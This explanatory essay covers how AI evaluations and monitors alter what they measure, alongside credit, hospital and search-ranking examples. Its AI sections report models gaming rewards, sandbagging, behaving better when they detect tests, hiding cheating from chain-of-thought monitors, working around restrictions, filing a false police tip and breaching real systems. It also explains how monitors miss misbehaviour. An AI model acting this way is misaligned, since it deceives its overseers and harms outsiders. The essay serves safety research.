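Some evidence comes from rewards during training, which affect a model more directly than a test score does afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem in February 2026 with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

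Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the tasks before continuing. This removed the behaviour that staff had seen, but rolling back a model is also a form of selection. A developer that rolls back whenever it notices cheating will tend to keep both versions that don't cheat and versions whose cheating is harder to see.

Developers can train models to avoid a failure that a published test has made well known. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but models have failed in other ways in newer scenarios, such as by altering records and hiding changes to code. Training may have fixed the known problem without improving behaviour more broadly, or the newer scenarios may be harder.

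### When a model detects a test

A model that behaves better during tests will appear safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in ordinary use but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, the evaluation will record misbehaviour in 4% of trials. If its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary use but detects 95% of tests, the recorded rate will fall to 1%, and the developer will see a fourfold improvement.

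Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. In a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the news service of the Indian brokerage Upstox, Anthropic found that suspecting a test had a "moderate effect" on the model's alignment-related behaviour, generally making it more compliant. Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests and examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

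A model might also do whatever it expects a grader to reward, whether or not it has identified a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded a certain coding style, while an authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.

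The researchers then measured how much more often a copy used a style when it had learned that the grader rewarded that style. If that copy used the style in 70% of its answers and the other copy used it in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, the gap tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers.

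The same method worked for honesty. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it broke a promise or falsified a report much more late in training than early in training. A good score on an honesty test might then show only that the model predicted honesty would be rewarded.

This is strong evidence that expectations about grading can affect behaviour, because the two copies differed only in the documents they had read. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because the o3 versions had not gone through safety training and the researchers had deliberately trained them on many documents about grading. Højmark and colleagues also cite system cards, the testing reports that developers publish with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, and the card for Claude Fable 5 reports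 that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its training environment for reward. Neither finding directly measures whether a model acts to please a grader.

### Results that trigger safeguards

Like the sepsis score, a bad evaluation result can be self-defeating, so a quiet record afterwards doesn't show that the evaluation was wrong.

Suppose evaluators estimate a 30% chance that a model will cause a serious incident within a year, and the developer then adds safeguards that cut the risk by nine-tenths. If the estimate was right, the chance of a year without a serious incident is now 97%. If the original risk was only 1%, the chance is 99.9%. These chances are so close that an incident-free year is very weak evidence about whether the estimate was right. Without the safeguards, they would have been 70% and 99%, and an incident-free year would have been some evidence that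 the estimate was too high.

Developers act on such results. After several Claude models reached real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models along with some higher-risk training. It moved its riskiest tests to more isolated environments and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment. A few months earlier, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

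Showing that safeguards prevented something is much harder. Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments may have prevented worse incidents, though it has an interest in thinking so. In a relevant experiment, it trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating, then gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside companies. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested misbehaved as much.

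A developer can copy a model and withhold a safeguard from the copy, a comparison that a hospital could not ethically run with patients. When Anthropic did this, it trained the copy on a concentrated set of environments it knew to be vulnerable, so the comparison exaggerates what the safeguards achieved. It shows that removing such environments can matter, but not that removing them prevented any particular incident.

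*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why a model's test score can differ from its later record. It represents deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C covers its users, tasks and oversight. For example, two hospitals might use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions, but in one of them the software makes the model ask about the patient's allergies and other medicines before it answers. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference.

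Safeguards usually change S or C, so a developer can make a system safer without changing M. The same safeguard can also affect models differently. In an experiment with three models, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that the same instructions for helping users check answers brought one model to the top score but made no measurable difference to another. A developer that reuses an old safeguard with a new model therefore has to test it again.

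### Tests that reached the real world

A lack of reported incidents can also mean that nobody noticed them. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had instructed it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. The police found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

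The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed restricted data on a website, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given.

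The cybersecurity incidents were more serious. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

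In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

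The tests may have helped cause the behaviour they recorded. Anthropic acknowledges that the false statement about internet access may have led models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It also notes that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creative workarounds, and that a model is more likely to go outside its limits if the task is impossible. Being told that a situation was only a test may have made these models behave worse, whereas suspecting a test had made Opus 4.6 more compliant.

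But the set-up was probably only part of the cause. Anthropic's preliminary assessment was that the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in ways that let them keep treating the exercise as a simulation, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. A developer would want to know about both tendencies before release.

These incidents have also changed how evaluators test later models. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring, and the UK institute no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests. Removing access protects outsiders but makes the tests less like ordinary use, so a model could find them easier to recognise.

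### Whether to publish evaluations

If training on text about misaligned AI makes later models worse, publishing evaluations could do more harm than good. The best evidence for this view is that documents about misaligned AI added late in training still affected models after post-training. Reports of real failures also attract news coverage, which adds many more copies of the same story to the training data.

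Any single report is unlikely to have this effect because it contains so little text. Tice and colleagues trained their main misalignment model on about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of added documents, roughly as much text as 200,000 reports of 20,000 words each. Even the version that received them only at the end of training was trained on the equivalent of nearly 20,000 reports.

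AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes a similar argument. It calls anything its writers publish "a drop in the ocean" and says that post-training usually overcomes the effects of such text unless the text is extremely prominent. The group has a stake in the question, since it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about dangerous AI that Tice and colleagues used as a source for some of their test questions. The group's argument is stronger for one text than for everything people write about AI. Removing most of that writing did reduce misaligned choices in the small models.

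Developers can respond to that risk by filtering their training data or adding alignment documents, without asking anyone to stop publishing. These measures lowered the small models' average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. OpenAI's results cast doubt on how much added documents would help larger models. But if documents about AI have little effect on those models, published evaluations probably do them little harm.

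The benefits of publishing are better documented. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a test environment prompted a search in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own. Anthropic found a fourth, which its first search had missed, while gathering records to share with METR, an independent evaluation group. Outside review can also test a company's conclusions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company judged the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions very low but not negligible, and it published METR's independent review alongside the report.

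On this evidence, developers should publish their findings. The case for withholding exact test questions and grading rules is stronger, because a model trained on them could pass without behaving any better. Tice and colleagues also see a case for filtering some technical details out of training data, such as how monitors read a model's reasoning, since these could help a model infer when someone is watching.

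## Automated monitors that affect the behaviour they watch

Evaluations sample a model's behaviour before release. To learn what the model does during training and in ordinary use, developers also run monitors, automated systems that read its actions or reasoning and flag suspected misbehaviour. If developers change the model in response to these flags, the monitor's next count of misbehaviour will partly reflect those changes.

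A monitor is usually another language model. The most useful text for it to read is often the monitored model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts or answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, compared monitors that read only this reasoning, only the model's actions and answers, or everything. Reading the reasoning alone worked much better than reading the actions and answers alone, and reading everything generally worked best.

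*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning can expose misbehaviour. On hard tasks, current models have to write down intermediate steps to solve them. On easier tasks, they often write down their reasoning anyway, but training could remove this tendency. Even on hard tasks, the written steps may look harmless and leave out the part that matters.

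When a monitor flags a case, the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it. These measures deal with a single case. A feedback loop forms when the flags also affect later training.

### How flags get back into training

Developers use monitors' flags to decide what to retrain. In 2025, OpenAI described a monitor that flagged a coding model's attempts during training to subvert the tests it was supposed to pass. Staff noticed two ways the model cheated that affected nearly all its training tasks. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had added training tasks for Mythos Preview after seeing problems in early internal use. These tasks penalised the model for behaviour such as giving itself extra access rights.

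Korbak and colleagues warn that even fixing the tasks where a monitor found cheating might, over several training runs, favour models whose reasoning is flagged less often. Training directly against a monitor's verdicts is riskier, because it can teach a model to avoid being flagged while it continues to cheat.

Developers also remove flagged cases from the data for later models, as Anthropic does when it filters transcripts for fine-tuning. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 111 cases of misbehaviour and the monitor catches 100. The filtered set still contains the other 11, but the same monitor will raise no alarms if staff run it again. Any misbehaviour that the next model learns from those transcripts will probably be of a kind that this monitor tends to miss.

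Human reviewers mainly examine the cases a monitor flags. The same selective observation occurs when police use scores to decide where to go and then record crime mostly in those places. Reviewers can correct the monitor's false alarms, but they rarely see the cases it missed. A monitor retrained on their decisions will get better at judging the kinds of case it already flags and learn little about the rest.

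### What fewer alarms can mean

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cases and raises 100 alarms per million actions, none of them false. There must then be about 111 cases per million actions. After the developer retrains the model, the monitor raises only 20 alarms per million. This drop has several possible explanations.

| Alarms per million actions | Share of cases the monitor catches | Actual cases per million |
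| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (before retraining) | 90% | 111 |
| 20 (after retraining) | 90% | 22 |
| 20 (after retraining) | 50% | 40 |
| 20 (after retraining) | 18% | 111 |

Retraining may have removed four-fifths of the misbehaviour, or it may have removed none and cut the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 18%. Either way, the monitor would raise the same number of alarms and reviewers would find 20 genuine cases among them, so the alarms can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. If there are still 111 cases, the other 91 are among nearly a million unflagged actions, and a reviewer who picked unflagged actions at random would have to read about 11,000 to find one.

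The sepsis score was also hard to judge after doctors acted on it, but their treatment changed only the patients' outcomes. Retraining a model can change both its behaviour and what it writes about that behaviour, so both explanations may be partly true.

The developer therefore needs a separate estimate of the detection rate, for example from planted test cases, and has to update it whenever the model changes. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating). For about 90% of these hacks, the monitor detected the behaviour often enough that staff would have rated it a severe problem. But that figure covers only kinds of cheating that Anthropic already knew about, so the company can't assume it applies to whatever a later model does.

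### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes or does. Guan and colleagues stress that it depends on both the model and the monitor. If a model reasons clearly in French, a monitor that can't read French will miss what the reasoning contains.

To measure monitorability, researchers need cases where they know the truth without relying on the monitor. Guan and colleagues use three types of test. In an intervention test, they change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model's answers change. In one example, they add a hint favouring one option in a four-option question. The model picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, so the hint must explain at least 60 of every 85 answers that pick the option, or 71%. Nobody can tell which answers those are, so the monitor gets full marks for detection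 if it attributes at least 71% of the 85 to the hint.

A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. If a model correctly works out the speed of a short-lived particle from its lifetime and the distance it travels, it almost certainly used one of a few results from relativity, and the monitor should be able to find that result in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, the outcome shows what the model did. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes every test, the model must have cheated.

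The researchers measure monitorability with a score they call g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and leaves 95% of innocent ones alone scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero.

More familiar measures, such as the share of alarms that are genuine, change when misbehaviour becomes rarer, even if the monitor works as before. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of outputs that involve misbehaviour and 99% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 outputs involve misbehaviour, 99% of its alarms are genuine. If only 10 do, half are. Its g-mean², the product of the two accuracy rates, is 0.98 in both cases, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

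But the score is still hard to estimate when there are few cases to detect. In one OpenAI training run, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) seemed to fall late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced this to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the test was counting ordinary wrong answers as sandbagging that the monitor had missed.

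The test now uses 18 of the 30 answers in each condition to decide whether a question shows a real effect, and scores the monitor only on the other 12. Under this rule, fewer than 10% of the questions were usable from about step 600 of the run, so the test would no longer produce a score and couldn't show whether a monitor would catch the model if it started sandbagging again.

Korbak and colleagues urged developers to publish monitorability results and use them in decisions about training and release. OpenAI has since promised to report such results with its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy.

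### When the reward is flawed

A monitor may miss most misbehaviour even if nobody has trained the model against the monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded only responses that exceeded it. Another asked the model to score two responses that people had liked equally, but the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini. The third asked for correct code but rewarded code that passed only some of the tests. Yan and Hewitt also trained control models with rewards that matched the instructions.

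By the end of training, 87% of outputs from the models trained on flawed rewards violated the instructions in the way the reward favoured, compared with 5% from the control models. The rewards depended only on the final output, so nothing directly encouraged the models to hide their reasoning. Yet a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations on average. A developer who assumed the monitor caught 90% of violations would estimate a fifth of the true number.

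The reasoning mostly discussed the task as the prompt described it. On the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long although the reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. In some coding runs the reasoning shrank to a few words, which left the monitor nothing to check. A more capable monitor improved the average monitorability score by only 0.09 or 0.12, depending on the version of the score. On the task with the bias towards Gemini, that monitor did not catch more violations, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias.

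Yan and Hewitt then tried describing the reward to the model. They showed another language model outputs with high and low rewards and asked it to describe what earned a high reward. They retrained each model from the start with this description in half its prompts. They updated the model as if the description had not been there, so that it would also learn to discuss the reward when given ordinary prompts. Detection rose from 18% to 85%.

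This made the misbehaviour easier to see but did little to stop it. Violations fell only from 87% to 79% of outputs, but a developer who judged by the number of alarms would have thought that the models were getting much worse. False alarms also increased. Some were a matter of definition, such as when a model tried to write code that would fail only some tests, but the code failed all of them. On the Gemini task, however, the monitor flagged control models that were behaving correctly. A developer who had an accurate description of a flawed reward might do better to fix the reward.

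### Why studies of training disagree

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability during two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found a similar early rise in two much smaller models, but its size depended on the training data. With a mixture of mathematics, coding, science and instruction-following tasks, the average score rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04, and with science alone it rose by 0.06 and then stopped rising. The models' abilities kept improving in most of these runs, with no consistent link to monitorability, so developers can't assume that a more capable model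 will be easier to monitor.

These results conflict with Yan and Hewitt's less than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues mostly tested whether a monitor could spot the influence of a hint in the prompt, and many of Guan and colleagues' tests were similar. A model that discusses its prompt will often mention the hint. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, the prompt gave no clue to the misbehaviour, which came entirely from past rewards. Monitorability also stayed low while their models learned a new kind of misbehaviour, rather than falling from a high level. A model could therefore do well on the hint tests and still give little sign of a habit it learned from a flawed reward.

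The disagreement about the length of reasoning is harder to resolve. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, but Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer reasoning during training could reduce the gains. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, one model wrote more reasoning than another but was harder to monitor, and the content of the reasoning explained the difference better than its length did. The three studies also used different monitors, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

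Ordinary training settings may also affect whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The reasoning matched the cheating in the run without a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but not in the run with one. Two runs are too few to establish the cause, but the penalty is common enough that the finding needs checking.

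Developers may be able to train for monitorability directly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) have a model write several pieces of reasoning for the same question, and reward those that make the resulting output easier to predict than the others do. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdicts, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular monitor. They tested the method on a coding model whose reasoning almost never revealed its cheating. The share of answers in which the model cheated fell from 86% to 27%, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37%.

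Per 1,000 answers, the monitor would have raised about 16 alarms before this training and about 128 afterwards, including false alarms, even though cheating fell by more than two-thirds. Anwar and colleagues call it "revelation" when a model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing, and "replacement" when its behaviour changes too. The drop in cheating means that at least part of this change was replacement, which could not be inferred from the number of alarms alone.

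### Rewards that saw the reasoning

Developers can also unintentionally influence what monitors read. Anthropic aims not to train its models against their reasoning. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

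Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one evaluation that gives a model a secret side task, earlier models that reasoned at length had almost never completed the task undetected. Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. Both the error and the model's greater general ability could have contributed to the increase.

Anthropic later revised its figures. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's August report, which estimated the share of affected episodes at 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz describes these as lower bounds. Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the problem, but then found more. According to Mowshowitz, the company now thinks the exposure did make Mythos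 Preview substantially harder to monitor.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that a simple audit would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected and an inspector who knows what to look for checks 100 at random, the chance of missing them all is about one in 4,000. An earlier error in Opus 4.6's training affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. Redwood also suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and tests whether the reward changes.

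Redwood notes that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models relied little on monitorability, which limited the consequences of these errors in one respect. Redwood also guesses that the errors are not the main reason Claude models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some of its training runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

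A developer needs to trace this kind of influence across several generations of models. Mythos Preview's early training included transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from transcripts of still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters with access to the reasoning had also screened some of the transcripts. A record of only Mythos Preview's own rewards would leave out both influences.

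Anthropic tries to keep its main monitors separate from the training they inform. When monitoring or an audit reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. They then train the model on data different from the test, and don't train it against the original monitors. This makes a later fall in alarms better evidence that the model has improved, although the monitors still influenced what staff chose to fix.

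In the example where alarms fell from 100 to 20, the developer should have records of whether the monitor's flags were used to filter training data between the two counts, what changes to training they prompted, and whether any reward depended on the model's reasoning. If any of these happened, the developer could no longer safely use the old 90% detection rate to conclude that only 22 cases remained.

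## How to measure and correct for a score's own effect

A score's effect is the difference between what happens when people use it and what would have happened in the same cases if they hadn't. A developer whose monitor raises fewer alarms can't measure that difference from the alarms, and a hospital whose sepsis score has become less accurate can't measure it from its records, because staff had already acted on the score. Both need some cases that the monitor or score did not influence.

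Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 patients a 20% risk of a complication. The hospital shows staff the score for a randomly chosen half of these patients and hides it for the rest.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Complications the model predicts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Complications that occur | 1,000 | 700 |
| Complication rate | 20% | 14% |

The scores shown to staff were chosen at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Showing the score lowered the risk by 6 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/5,000 + 0.14 × 0.86/5,000), or about 0.75 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 7.5 points.

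An analyst who checked calibration only on patients whose scores were shown would find 700 complications instead of 1,000 and conclude that the model was wrong. Retraining on those patients would lower the score to 14%, which carries the same danger as retraining the sepsis score. The patients whose scores were hidden show that the model was right about what happens without the score, and the hospital can safely retrain on their records. For the same reason, a counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that were randomly hidden.

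The 6 points depend on what these staff did with the score. A hospital with too few nurses to act on the score might get no benefit from the same model.

### What existing records can show

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when an institution can estimate a score's effect without running a trial. They write the quantity they want as

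E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

This is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" means that the prediction comes from an intervention instead of the model's calculation.

Researchers can seldom measure a score's own effect from ordinary records, because a model normally gives the same score to everyone with the same features. If every patient with a fast-growing tumour has a low score, nobody can tell from the records how much of their mortality comes from the tumour and how much from doctors' reactions to the score.

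Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which analysts can separate a score's own effect from other influences on the outcome. In the first, an institution adds random noise to its predictions, for example to protect privacy, so similar people receive different scores. In the second, an institution groups scores into a few categories, which allows comparisons like the one between Wisconsin pupils on either side of a boundary. In the third, the deployed model is more complex than the true relationship between features and outcomes, which is harder for an analyst to confirm.

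In all three, the institution must have stored each prediction alongside the outcome. The analysis also assumes that predictions leave people's features unchanged and affect only the person they are about.

Without stored predictions, forecasts become wrong as soon as the model changes. Suppose each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to a borrower's chance of default, and a new model raises a group's score from 20% to 30%. A forecast fitted to the old defaults will be five points too low, however many old loans it used.

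### Randomising wards, schools and dates

Hiding scores patient by patient may not show what would happen without them, because the scores staff do see can change how they treat the other patients. A nurse who notices that the model flags patients with a fast heartbeat may start watching all such patients, including those whose scores are hidden. Extra attention to flagged patients may also leave staff less time for patients with hidden scores.

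A cluster-randomised trial reduces this problem by choosing whole wards, hospitals or schools at random to receive the score, as the trial of dropout warnings in 73 Midwestern schools did. The main drawback is a less precise estimate, because patients in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If the 10,000 patients came from 100 wards of equal size and the correlation within wards was 0.02, the variance would be about three times as large (1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98), and the standard error would rise from 0.75 to about 1.3 points.

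With a staggered introduction, every site eventually gets the score, but on different dates. Analysts compare sites that have it with sites still waiting in the same month, so a winter rise in infections affects both groups. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, introduced a warning score for deteriorating patients this way at 19 hospitals. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported in 2020 that, after adjustment for other differences, patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if their hospital was already using the system. Specialist nurses reviewed the alerts remotely, so the result measures the combined effect of the score and the nurses' reviews.

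These designs estimate the effect of using a score, but a feedback loop also includes retraining. To measure the whole loop, a hospital group would need to keep a separate model for each set of wards and retrain it only on that set's records. If both sets supplied data to one model, as treatment and control days did in the Los Angeles policing trial, any distortion would also affect the comparison group.

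A trial at one bank also can't measure what happens when every bank tightens lending at once. Researchers can estimate that effect only by comparing whole markets or modeling how firms react. Regulators may have to use market-wide remedies, such as countercyclical buffers, before they have a precise estimate.

### Random loans and random interest rates

A bank can learn about the applicants it rejects by approving a few of them at random. Suppose its model rejects 10,000 applicants a year, the bank approves a random 200 of them anyway, and 44 default. The estimated default rate for the whole rejected group is 22%, with a standard error of about three points. When the bank retrains its model, it counts each of the 200 as 50 rejected applicants, much as the urn correction gives more weight to crimes found in places that police rarely visit. If the bank loses $4,000 on each default and earns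 $800 on each repaid loan, its net loss on the 200 loans is about $51,000.

For *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman had a South African lender reconsider applicants chosen at random from 787 it had narrowly rejected. The loans cost about 200% a year, yet those selected were better off on a range of measures, and some evidence suggested that the lender made a profit. The experiment covered only marginal applicants, so it does not show what would have happened to those with the worst scores.

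Random approval fills the gap in the data, but the bank would also have to vary the interest rate to learn whether a high rate causes defaults. In *Observing Unobservables* (2009), Karlan and Zinman describe an experiment with 58,000 mailed loan offers. Some borrowers accepted one interest rate and then learned they would pay a lower one. Borrowers who had accepted the same offer could therefore pay different rates, which separates the rate's effect on repayment from its effect on who borrows. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that the terms of a loan affect repayment.

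### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A hospital can also avoid some of the confusion by changing what its model predicts. An ordinary model estimates the risk of low blood pressure under whatever care past patients received. A better-defined model would give two estimates, such as a 30% risk without early treatment and a 12% risk with it. If staff then treat the patient and blood pressure doesn't drop, that outcome is consistent with the 12% estimate, and the warning no longer looks like a false alarm.

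Doctors in Britain already use a tool of this kind, called Predict, for breast cancer. It estimates a patient's chance of survival after surgery alone and after surgery followed by treatments such as chemotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour approaches that account for the causal effect of treatment, because accuracy under past care doesn't tell a doctor whom to treat. In their radiotherapy example, a model that estimated survival with and without radiotherapy would have shown the centre that it was about to withdraw treatment from the patients who benefited.

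The risk without treatment is hard to estimate. If doctors gave early treatment mainly to the patients who looked sickest, a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients will make the treatment seem worse than it is. The model needs data from randomised trials, or records that include everything doctors considered when they chose whom to treat. The estimate also gets harder to check as treatment becomes universal.

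### Measuring a search engine's influence

Performative power measures how much a company could change people's outcomes by changing its algorithm. If a₀ is what the company does now, a is an alternative, and z is the outcome for one person or one search, then

PP = the maximum, over all alternatives a, of the average of E|z(a₀) − z(a)|.

For a bank, z could be whether a borrower defaults, and the alternatives could be other scoring rules. A bank with almost no performative power could treat changes in its data as ordinary drift.

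In 2024, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt measured performative power for online search, in a paper named after MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera*. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before users saw them. For a given search, it might swap the top two results or leave the page unchanged. More than 80 people used the extension for five months and made about 57,000 searches.

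Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. On pages with adverts or shopping boxes, the lower position and these extra elements together cut clicks by 66%. The effects on Bing seemed larger, but participants used it too little for a precise estimate.

The experiment needed no cooperation from Google, which makes the method attractive to regulators. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping service and demoting rivals, often by several places. Part of the dispute was about how much position affects clicks. The estimate is a lower bound on Google's power over clicks, partly because the researchers tried only a few arrangements. The estimate also assumes that one altered page doesn't change how a person behaves on the next search, which would be less plausible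 if the extension had made results noticeably worse for months.

An outsider can test the effect of a web page's layout by rearranging it, but can't change a bank's interest rates to test the effect of a credit score. To measure the score's performative power, a regulator would need the bank's help or a past change in the score that affected only some borrowers.

### Scores that allow for gaming

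When people change their behaviour to improve a score, a developer can try to predict those changes and build them into the model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this in a field experiment in Kenya. They built a phone app that resembled the "digital credit" apps popular there, which base lending decisions partly on how people use their phones. They could not legally make loans, so the app paid cash rewards instead. For example, some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income.

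The researchers first recorded how 1,557 participants used their phones without any incentive. In other weeks they offered random payments for particular actions, for example three shillings for each text message sent in the evening. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones.

If a score gives a behaviour the weight β, the model predicts that a person will change it by β/c, where the cost parameter c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), gives the figures for the income score. The standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and texts had a cost parameter of 0.035, so a typical participant should send about 11 fewer a week. The same rule added 0.625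 cents for each outgoing call, but calls had a cost parameter of 0.591, so the participant should make only about one more. The adjusted rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents per text, which lowers the predicted drop to about three texts a week, and left the weight on calls almost the same.

In the final stage, Björkegren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a standard or an adjusted rule, and either showed them the formula or kept it secret. Revealing the formula made the standard rules perform 23% worse and the adjusted rules 9.3% worse. The researchers estimate that the adjustment reduced this loss by 59%, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. A lender that adjusted its score this way could therefore explain it to applicants and lose less accuracy than with a standard score.

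The experiment is a good test of gaming but a limited guide to lending. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the score predicted income poorly even without manipulation. Participants who saw the income formula changed their phone use in the predicted direction on average, but the estimates were too noisy to show much about any one behaviour. The score also had no effect on participants' income, whereas a lender's score can affect default through the interest rate. The adjustment corrects for changes in features, so it would not stop a self-fulfilling score.

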